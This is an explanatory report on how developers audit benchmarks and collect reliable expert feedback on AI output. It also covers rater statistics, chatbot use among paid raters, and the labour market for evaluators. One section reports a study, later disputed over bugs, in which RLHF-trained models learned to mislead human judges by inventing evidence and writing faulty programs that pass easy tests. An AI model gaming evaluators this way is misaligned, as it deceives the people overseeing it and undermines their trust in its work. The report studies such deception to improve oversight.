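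The auditors settled these cases by repairing unclear questions, deriving missing solutions and discarding questions they couldn't repair. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, though the second figure covers fewer questions. Most of the rise came when the auditors graded the answers against their own solutions, before they had changed any questions.

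For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which the grader had marked every attempt wrong. Such an audit can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but not wrong answers that were marked correct. A fair audit would also sample the answers marked correct. Ideally, the auditors would work out their own answer before seeing the model's, because a persuasive solution could sway them.

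### Convincing wrong answers

People who can't solve a problem themselves often judge an answer by the explanation that comes with it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave school leavers difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with AI answers and explanations. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. The participants were in groups of 25, and each group saw different explanations.

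The last column of the table shows d′ calculated from the results, where a hit is a rejected wrong answer and a false alarm is a rejected right answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
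| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support only the weaker claim that people who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Those who saw the full reasoning did equally well at telling the two apart, as measured by d′, because they accepted more of the right answers. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18, so the differences between the groups may be due to chance.

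The evidence that everyone did badly is much clearer. Even the highest d′ is about a third of the 1.645 in Gan and Gan's example, and people accepted around half of the wrong answers regardless of what they were shown.

People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their verdicts were correct. Asking evaluators whether a tool helps them therefore can't replace testing them with and without it.

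More worryingly, training on human feedback may make models better at fooling people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved wrong work more often. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, and the share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18 percentage points.

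The models learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests, to imitate a hurried reviewer.

The study's main claim is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge in a post about the same work, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that their counter-evidence is not comprehensive, so it is still unclear whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. A developer can check a particular model for it by running the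 same detection test on the model's work before and after training. A fall in the evaluators' d′ while the model's accuracy stays the same would be the warning sign.

### Combining people with an AI judge

An AI judge can be more accurate than people overall and still need their help on some cases. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), tested this on the task of judging whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate.

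The AI judge split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

On the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 62% or lower, the order reversed, with the judge right on 60.5% and the majority answer from people right on 71.3%. Letting people decide these sentences and the judge decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, better than either alone. This worked because the judge's confidence was lower where it was likely to be wrong, and people had much less trouble with those sentences.

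Jain and colleagues then compared nine ways of showing people the judge's work. Only one significantly raised individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and selected quotations but left out the judge's reasoning and verdict. This evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the judge was right, and did not lower their accuracy when the judge was wrong.

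Also showing people the judge's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the judge was right, at about 85%, but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, or automation bias, in which people follow a tool's bad advice and miss problems it fails to flag. Gan and Gan cite earlier research showing that experts are prone to it too, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it. The raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment had read several warnings that the judge might be wrong.

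The combined accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who saw the evidence. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, the combined accuracy reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help.

By that round, the average rater working alone was right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, the search results and quotations no longer helped, perhaps because practised raters already find the evidence that matters. Showing the judge's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate on these sentences. The judge is right on only about 60% of them, so a rater who does better than that would tend to lose accuracy by following it. Jain and colleagues tracked a group that improved and did not compare strong raters with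 weak ones, so this is only indirect evidence about the best experts. It is still a good reason to repeat the test, with and without AI help, as evaluators gain experience.

Most of the combined system's remaining errors were in sentences that no person saw. At 91.3% accuracy, it got about 167 sentences wrong, and the judge had decided roughly 125 of these with high confidence. Better raters or better assistance for the difficult sentences would not have caught these high-confidence errors.

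### Cases that no expert can settle

Jain and colleagues could calculate accuracy because high-quality raters had already labelled every sentence. A model that surpasses its evaluators will produce work that nobody can reliably label. Several methods can still settle some of these cases.

One way to check an answer is to compare independent solutions. If two people or models use different methods and get the same eight-digit number, they are very unlikely to have done so by luck. This is an advantage of the numerical answers in *TheoPhysEval*. Agreement between several copies of one model is much weaker evidence, because they may share a misconception.

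Another approach is to divide the checking. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. But one specialist could check the starting equations, another the numerical method, and a program the arithmetic. Someone would also have to check how the parts fit together, since there can be errors there too.

A tester can also take work that is already trusted, such as a proof that a proof checker has accepted or a program that has run reliably for years, then introduce an error and see whether evaluators find it. The tester knows where the error is, even if they couldn't have produced the original work. This measures how well people can judge work beyond their own ability, but only for the kinds of error that the tester can invent.

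Less evidence supports having models argue opposite sides. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate did no better than people without help. Palod and colleagues got more favourable results, but their groups were small.

These methods will leave some cases unsettled, at least until a prediction can be checked or a patient's condition becomes clear. A developer should label these cases unresolved and leave them out of both the answer key and the reward, because using an expert's guess instead would train the model towards that guess. The developer should also count them. If the unresolved share of a model's work grows with each new version, the model is probably moving beyond what its evaluators can judge.

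## Collecting expert feedback of reliable quality

Someone who passes a detection test can still give bad feedback if the question is vague, the deadline is too short or they have a chatbot do the work. Developers guard against these problems by collecting judgements in several steps.

Suppose a developer wants pharmacists to judge 2,000 model answers about whether two drugs are safe to take together. If a pharmacist needs five minutes per answer, judging each answer once would take about 167 hours. The table shows how many hours the full process might take with 12 pharmacists. The hours are illustrative.

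| Step | Main choice | Expert hours | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the judgement | Yes or no, a scale, or a comparison | 16 | Experts reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons |
| Recruit and screen | Credentials, a work sample, or both | 30 | People who passed do badly on gold items |
| Write instructions | General rules, or rules with borderline examples | 10 | Raters keep asking the same question |
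| Pilot | How many answers everyone judges | 30 | Disagreements cluster on one kind of case |
| Place gold items | Easy or difficult, and how many | 50 | Nobody ever misses one |
| Judge each answer three times | Every answer, or only a sample | 500 | Agreement rises suddenly |
| Combine the judgements | Majority vote or weighted votes | Almost none | A few raters decide nearly every case |
| Settle disputes | Discussion, an adjudicator, or no verdict | 160 | The same dispute keeps coming back |
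| Audit a sample | Which labels to recheck | 38 | Errors among unanimous labels |
| Record the source of each label | How much to log | Almost none | Nobody can trace a bad label |
| Refresh | When to replace old cases | Varies | Gold scores hold steady while users report new errors |

The total is about 830 hours, five times as long as judging each answer once would take. If three pharmacists judged only a quarter of the answers and one pharmacist judged each of the rest, the total would fall to about 460 hours, but 1,500 labels would each depend on one person's opinion.

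### From the question to the pilot

A developer who asks pharmacists "Is this a good answer?" lets each of them apply their own standard. It is narrower to ask "Could a patient who followed this answer come to serious harm?", and the developer can check many of the verdicts against drug references. A five-point scale would record how dangerous an answer is, but people use scales differently. Having pharmacists compare two answers is quick, but doesn't reveal when both are dangerous.

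Experts may need help writing evaluation criteria. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The teaching experts struggled to design the criteria because they knew little about AI, so they wrote them together with the developers.

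A developer recruiting pharmacists can check their licences to confirm that they are qualified, and use a work sample, ideally scored with d′, to find out whether they can do the particular task. Approval ratings on recruitment platforms are much weaker evidence. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and admitted only people with approval ratings above 98%. They still suspected most respondents of using AI. About 41% also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

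Simple consistency checks catch some false identities. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests comparing people's age with how long they say they have lived at their address.

The most useful instructions explain borderline cases, such as an answer that is right for most adults but dangerous for someone with kidney disease. They should let raters answer "can't tell", because otherwise the data will include guesses that look like judgments. They should also specify what help from AI is acceptable.

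In the pilot, all 12 pharmacists judge the same 30 answers and give their reasons. The developer rewrites any instruction that they interpret differently, and uses the time they took to set pay and deadlines. A trial run can also expose mechanical faults that garble questions, which prevent even an excellent expert from giving a useful judgement. Reviewers of early versions of *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial exams, found that software had mistaken lists of conditions for answer options and copied page-break notes into questions.

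### Gold items that a chatbot gets wrong

During the main work, each pharmacist judges about 500 ordinary answers and 50 gold items. A score of 80% on 50 items has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so gold items can identify a careless rater but can't rank the good ones.

Easy gold items mostly test attention, and a rater who copies a chatbot's answers will pass them. The gold set should therefore include cases that popular chatbots get wrong. The developer also needs to replace items regularly, because raters talk to one another and may learn to recognise the gold items.

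If several good raters get the same gold item wrong, its reference answer may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied this idea to statistics exams, with models in place of raters. It rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. This check takes little effort, but it can't find a wrong answer that the models also give.

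### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

Suppose three pharmacists independently judge whether answers are dangerous, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right on 51.2% of the answers, and exactly two are right on 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. Any two of them agree on 68% of the answers, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If half the answers are dangerous, two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's κ subtracts chance agreement, then divides by the most that anyone could achieve beyond it:

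$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.68 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.36$$

κ depends on the cases as well as the raters. If only one answer in ten is dangerous, the same pharmacists each call 26% of the answers dangerous, and chance agreement rises to $0.26^2 + 0.74^2$, or 61.5%. They are as accurate as before and still agree on 68% of the answers, but κ falls to 0.17. Requiring the same κ of every project is therefore a mistake.

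Krippendorff's α is a similar measure that can handle rating scales, missing judgements and more than two raters. Like κ, it can be negative, which means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. In the mental health study by Jafari and colleagues, α was −0.203 on one of the scales.

Now suppose all three pharmacists secretly copy the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time. They agree on every answer, so κ is a perfect 1, but their majority is right only 80% of the time, compared with 89.6% when they worked independently. High agreement alone therefore doesn't show that labels are accurate.

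Shared mistakes on gold items are more informative. Two independent pharmacists would both be wrong on about two of the 50 items, while two who copied the same chatbot would both be wrong on about ten. Difficult items can also lead honest raters to make the same mistakes, so this pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove copying.

### Estimating reliability from overlapping labels

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each rater is without an answer key, using the pattern of agreement among raters who judged the same cases.

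The simplest version assumes that rater $i$ has the same accuracy $p_i$ on dangerous and safe answers, and that raters make their mistakes independently. If raters $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of the answers, then

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Suppose pharmacists A and B agree on 74% of the answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The left side of the formula is then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third leaves only A's accuracy:

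$$(2p_A - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64$$

If A does better than chance, $2p_A - 1$ is 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

The developer can then weight their votes. Suppose A calls an answer safe, while B and C call it dangerous. If half of all answers are dangerous, A's verdict alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is safe. B's and C's verdicts give odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 that it is dangerous, or 6 to 1 together. The answer therefore has a 9 in 15, or 60%, chance of being safe, even though the majority called it dangerous. Across all answers, weighted voting would be right 90% of the time and majority voting 87.6%.

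The full method allows each rater to have different error rates for dangerous and safe answers, and doesn't require everyone to judge every case. It first estimates each rater's error rates by treating the majority verdicts as correct. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each answer is dangerous, re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats these two calculations until the numbers stop changing.

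Copying can make this method's estimates badly wrong because it breaks the assumption that mistakes are independent. Suppose A and B copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, while C works honestly and is also right 80% of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 68% of the answers. The formula then estimates accuracy at 100% for A and B and 68% for C, so the developer would ignore the only pharmacist who didn't copy.

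Gold items can reveal this error because they measure accuracy directly. The method also assumes that each case has one right answer. If raters disagree on principle, it will rate those who hold a defensible minority view as unreliable.

### Settling disputes

Three independent pharmacists who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 48% of the answers. Having them discuss a disagreement is a cheap way to find out whether someone misread the case, but the most confident person may win the argument. A senior pharmacist who hasn't seen the votes gives a more independent verdict but costs more. Some cases should stay unresolved, such as when the answer depends on a dose that the question doesn't give.

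The adjudicator should write a reason for each decision. If the same reason keeps appearing, the instructions need a new rule. The developer should also keep the original votes, because a later audit may show that the adjudicator was wrong.

### Auditing Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, began to doubt the benchmark's biology and chemistry answers while testing its own system. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of those answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

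The 29% figure is disputed. According to a discussion of *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, the benchmark's makers ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%. Even at that lower rate, nearly one question in five could penalise a model for a correct answer.

Part of the problem probably came from the makers' decision to keep only questions that leading models failed. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so faulty questions are more likely to be kept. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. Removing every question where the models' answer matched the key leaves 190 sound questions and up to 50 faulty ones. Filtering alone can therefore raise the error rate from 5% to as much as about 21%.

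*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole HLE benchmark. Outside experts first assessed each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and another group of experts weighed the evidence. They approved 668 questions unchanged.

When a faulty question seemed fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a final group chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions, though some had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. One chemistry question originally listed molecular masses that made its equation impossible to satisfy. The remaining 689 questions stayed uncertain because the experts disagreed, the evidence was inadequate, or nobody involved had the right expertise.

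Scores rose sharply on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2's score, for example, rose from 14% to 52% on these questions and from 33% to 43% on the full benchmark. Some of the gain could reflect a bias towards models, because model answers helped the experts identify and repair faults. However, in a separate review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also found wrong or physically impossible answers in 16 of 99 physics questions from the benchmark.

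A smaller audit can be enough to estimate an error rate. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with misleading context, auditors checked 150 of 959 items. The team fixed the sample in advance and drew from each question type, so nobody could choose convenient cases. The auditors found one fault, which suggests the true rate is below about 4%. But they assumed the source facts were correct, so they couldn't have found the kind of factual error that FutureHouse reported. The pharmacists' audit should therefore recheck the facts and include labels on which everyone agreed.

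### How often paid raters use AI

The best-known estimate of AI use by paid raters dates from 2023 and is now out of date. It was that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) used the same kind of task on another platform, Prolific, because summarising is laborious for people and easy for models. These studies therefore provide little evidence about AI use in shorter or more interesting work.

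In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey to people on Prolific and MTurk. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted repeatedly into the answer boxes, or admitted using AI. This was 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the 8% is four people, but the difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

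*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* supports the lower figure with a larger sample. It examined the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025 and found that about 9% submitted text they couldn't have typed, despite measures to discourage this.

Other figures sound higher because they measure something else. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something, but people also do this for innocent reasons. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used AI for at least some of their survey answers. That is the share of users who had ever done so, not the share of answers that came from AI.

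All of these people were research participants, mostly writing short answers. Credentialed experts may use AI less, because they could lose a contract, or more, because their tasks take hours. A developer should measure how often its own raters use AI before relying on any of these figures.

### Detection and false accusations

A keystroke log can show that a rater pasted 200 words without typing them, but not that a pharmacist asked a chatbot for a verdict before clicking "dangerous". When a label requires only a click, gold items that chatbots get wrong are a better way to detect chatbot use.

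Other common signs of AI use are unreliable. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had seen AI-generated answers in their own data. Nearly two-thirds of those 44 treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance.

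Good performance doesn't prove that people worked without AI either. In the keystroke study, people who appeared to use AI did much better than the rest, so a developer that kept only its top performers could favour them. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, apparent AI users did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, perhaps because they used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

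Blocking copy and paste has drawbacks too. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of people still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

Automatic detectors can make false accusations even if their error rates are low. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* reports that the company's tool is right 98.7% of the time when it flags an answer as AI-generated, and wrongly flags only 0.6% of genuine answers. The 98.7% figure depends on how common AI answers are. Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers come from AI and the tool catches them all. It will also flag about six of the 920 genuine answers, so 94% of its accusations will be right. If only 20 answers come from AI, the share falls to 77%.

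The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of answers a rater writes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, an honest rater who writes 200 answers has about a 70% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. A single flag should therefore lead to a conversation or a second look, not dismissal. In practice, 17 of the 44 researchers rejected submissions they believed came from AI, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld pay.

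### Permitting disclosed AI help

A complete ban on AI use gives honest raters a reason to hide harmless uses, such as correcting their English. Of the 120 people who told Velutharambath and colleagues when using AI was acceptable, about half accepted it in some circumstances, most often for polishing language. About 12% said it was never acceptable in crowdsourced work. Some argued that there is no point in paying people if AI output is good enough.

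That objection is persuasive when AI makes the judgement, but less so when AI only helps the rater express it. The developer could let pharmacists use AI to find sources or correct grammar, but require them to record their own verdict first. Pharmacists would also state which tool they used and what it did. The developer could then compare the gold scores of labels made with and without AI, which is impossible if raters conceal their use of it.

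Even editing with a language model can change a writer's meaning, so raters should keep their original wording when their explanations will serve as training data. Raters must also be able to disclose permitted use of a language model without losing pay, or they will soon stop disclosing it.

### Pay, deadlines and cancelled projects

For a March 2026 report in The Verge and New York Magazine, journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. According to the Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), almost all of them said that projects required more work in less time and for less pay as they went on.

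One retail expert had to write tasks that an AI model would fail. Her time limit fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her task too hard for them, then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written. The company's deadline had made AI the easiest way to meet the target, even though the company was paying for human expertise. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a model can fail such a task because it is badly written rather than hard, and a rushed expert is more likely to write a bad task.

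A screenwriter on another project switched off the timer while reading instructions and worked unpaid whenever a task overran. This is unfair to the worker, and it makes the developer's records understate how long tasks take. If enough people do it, managers will see tasks finished within the limit and conclude that the limit is reasonable.

Unpredictable hours also make people tired. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a passage in which new work arrives at 7pm and workers ask how long it will last, to know whether they can sleep. When nobody answers, they swap tips on staying awake. A developer can check for fatigue effects by comparing gold scores early and late in a shift.

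Sudden cancellations waste the training that raters have received. One writer's first project for Mercor paused after two days, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. In November 2025, the company ended a project called Musen and offered people work on another at $16 an hour. A contractor told Business Insider that the tasks were the same "but for $5 less an hour". Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that thousands of workers lost contracts in such changes. Experienced raters who leave take their understanding of borderline cases with them, and their replacements may apply the instructions differently.

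Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that some work pays $150 an hour or more but remains precarious. Experts are also motivated by more than money. The teaching experts in Szymanski and colleagues' study took part because they trusted the institution and wanted to shape a tool for their own community, but they still tired of repetitive tasks.

These accounts show how bad conditions can spoil data, but not how often they do. To provide better evidence, a planned trial in the AEA RCT Registry would randomly assign about 3,000 people to different levels of pay, bonuses and penalties for AI use, then measure how many use AI. Until there are results, a developer can run a smaller test by giving some raters more time and comparing their scores on gold questions with those of other raters.

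### Protecting and refreshing the data

For each label, the developer should record who made it and when, which version of the instructions they followed, what AI help they had, and which model wrote the answer being labeled. If the developer finds that one pharmacist copied from a chatbot, it can then remove that person's labels without discarding the whole dataset.

These records need protection because suppliers hold sensitive material about both clients and workers. Mercor, for example, interviews applicants on camera, runs background checks and requires monitoring software on their computers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company suffered a security breach in March 2026 and lost Meta's business as a result. Secure storage is a part of data quality that agreement scores do not measure.

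A leak can make an evaluation unreliable even if every label is correct. Raters who have seen the gold answers can pass without doing the work, and a model trained on leaked cases will look better than it is. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the gold answers to themselves and giving each supplier only the cases it needs. After a leak, they should treat every exposed case as public and replace it.

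Suppliers can also go out of business. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama, which had labelled data for Meta and OpenAI, began to liquidate in November 2026 and blamed lawsuits. Developers should therefore keep their own copies of the original votes and records, not just the final labels.

Even well-maintained labels become less useful as the model makes new kinds of errors. The developer should collect answers from each new version, repeat the pilot on a small sample and write gold items for the new errors. New professional exams, where available, are another source of cases, as in *JFinBench*.

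Replacing cases makes scores harder to compare over time. *MisleadQA* left the faulty item in its released benchmark so that earlier results would still refer to the same questions. A developer can keep a fixed set for comparisons, with a list of known faults, and a current set for finding new errors. It should also have raters judge some old cases again without telling them that the cases are repeats. If their verdicts on the same answers have changed, that shift may explain an apparent change in the model.

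## Who supplies expert evaluation and whether new experts are being trained

An AI developer can usually hire 12 pharmacists or 200 lawyers within weeks through companies that recruit professionals as contractors. This supply depends on people who learned their profession in ordinary jobs, mostly before AI could do any of the work.

### From crowd workers to professionals

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors with a screening test. Developers now also pay for professional knowledge. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg article, reports advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physics specialist and $120 for a software engineer. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, and data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs. Advisor Perspectives'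 *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes this as the one clear case so far of AI creating a new kind of work.

Most of the work pays much less than the headlines suggest. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board's count from 5 December, puts the median at $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some of that gap must come from differences in the work, which ranges from routine labelling to specialist review. But few established lawyers would work for $24 an hour, so a developer that pays that rate will mostly get people with no better offer. Contractors earn less than these advertised rates if they work unpaid when a task overruns.

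### Mercor's revenue and what it pays for

Mercor's sales show how fast demand has grown. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports, from the company's financial documents, that gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. That implies about $360 million for 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

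A Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that revenue had reached a rate of $2 billion a year, double the rate four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

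Foody also says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but that number is a poor guide to how many people are evaluating models. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Those contractors make up 0.6% of the network and earn an average of about $133 a day, or less than three hours' pay at the median rate of $50 an hour. The daily total roughly matches two-thirds of $2 billion a year, so the company's figures are at least consistent with the leaked ones. None of these figures measures how many of the five million could pass a detection test in their own field.

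A few developers could shrink this market quickly, and Mercor has already lost Meta as a customer. Mercor is trying to broaden its customer base, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it hopes to sell to Chinese developers. In its forecasts for investors, Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from makers of foundation models by 2030.

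In the same forecasts, Mercor's gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay) rises from 33% in the second quarter to 56% in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44% of revenue instead of two-thirds. Revenue would have to exceed $3 billion a year for them to earn as much in total as they did at the $2 billion rate. Mercor evidently expects to earn more revenue from each hour of expert time, partly by selling simulated workplaces. Companies tend to give investors optimistic forecasts, but if this one is right, Mercor's revenue could grow strongly without much growth in demand for experts.

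### Why layoffs can hide a coming shortage

Some expert evaluators have lost other jobs. Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who was laid off in 2024, now critiques AI-generated news articles for Mercor, according to a Wall Street Journal interview cited by Futurism. His layoff, whatever its cause, made an experienced journalist available to AI developers as an evaluator.

Automation can raise the supply of evaluators before lowering it, because experts who lose their jobs can start rating answers within weeks, while a lack of entry-level jobs reduces the number of experts only years later, when the beginners would have become experts. In the meantime, developers see many well-qualified applicants at modest rates and have little reason to suspect a problem. Pay is a poor warning signal because it reflects how many experts are looking for work today. By the time it rises, the beginners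 who were never hired have missed years of training.

The expertise available from applicants can also shrink faster than the number of applicants, because a laid-off journalist who no longer reports will gradually know less about how reporters work. To find out whether new experts are being trained, a developer has to look at how many people are entering the professions it depends on.

### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

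The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 revision follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. It then compares employment in each group and age band with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

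Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure of 19% is the gap between these groups. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would be if those occupations had grown as fast as the others. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

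Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses across the economy. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. It was widest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it to help with tasks, employment was flat or rising. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and faster for older workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice, which is close to the pattern Al-Dahle fears.

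It is unclear how far the figure applies to any particular profession. The exposed occupations include receptionists and bank tellers, few of whom would have become evaluators of expert work. Most American doctors and lawyers are still studying for much of the time between ages 22 and 25, so the figure is weak evidence about entry to medicine or law. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list lawyers among the desk jobs with relatively low exposure.

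### Rival explanations for the gap

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, any of which might explain the gap. To examine some of these differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, this time at firms they could follow back to 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
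| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| All three together | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, although the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after all three adjustments its margin of error includes zero.

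The result for education has two possible explanations, and these data are not enough to tell which is right. Graduate occupations may have suffered for some other reason, such as the pandemic's disruption of schooling, which would mean the smaller figure is closer to the truth. Or AI may be best at what people learn in college, so adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect.

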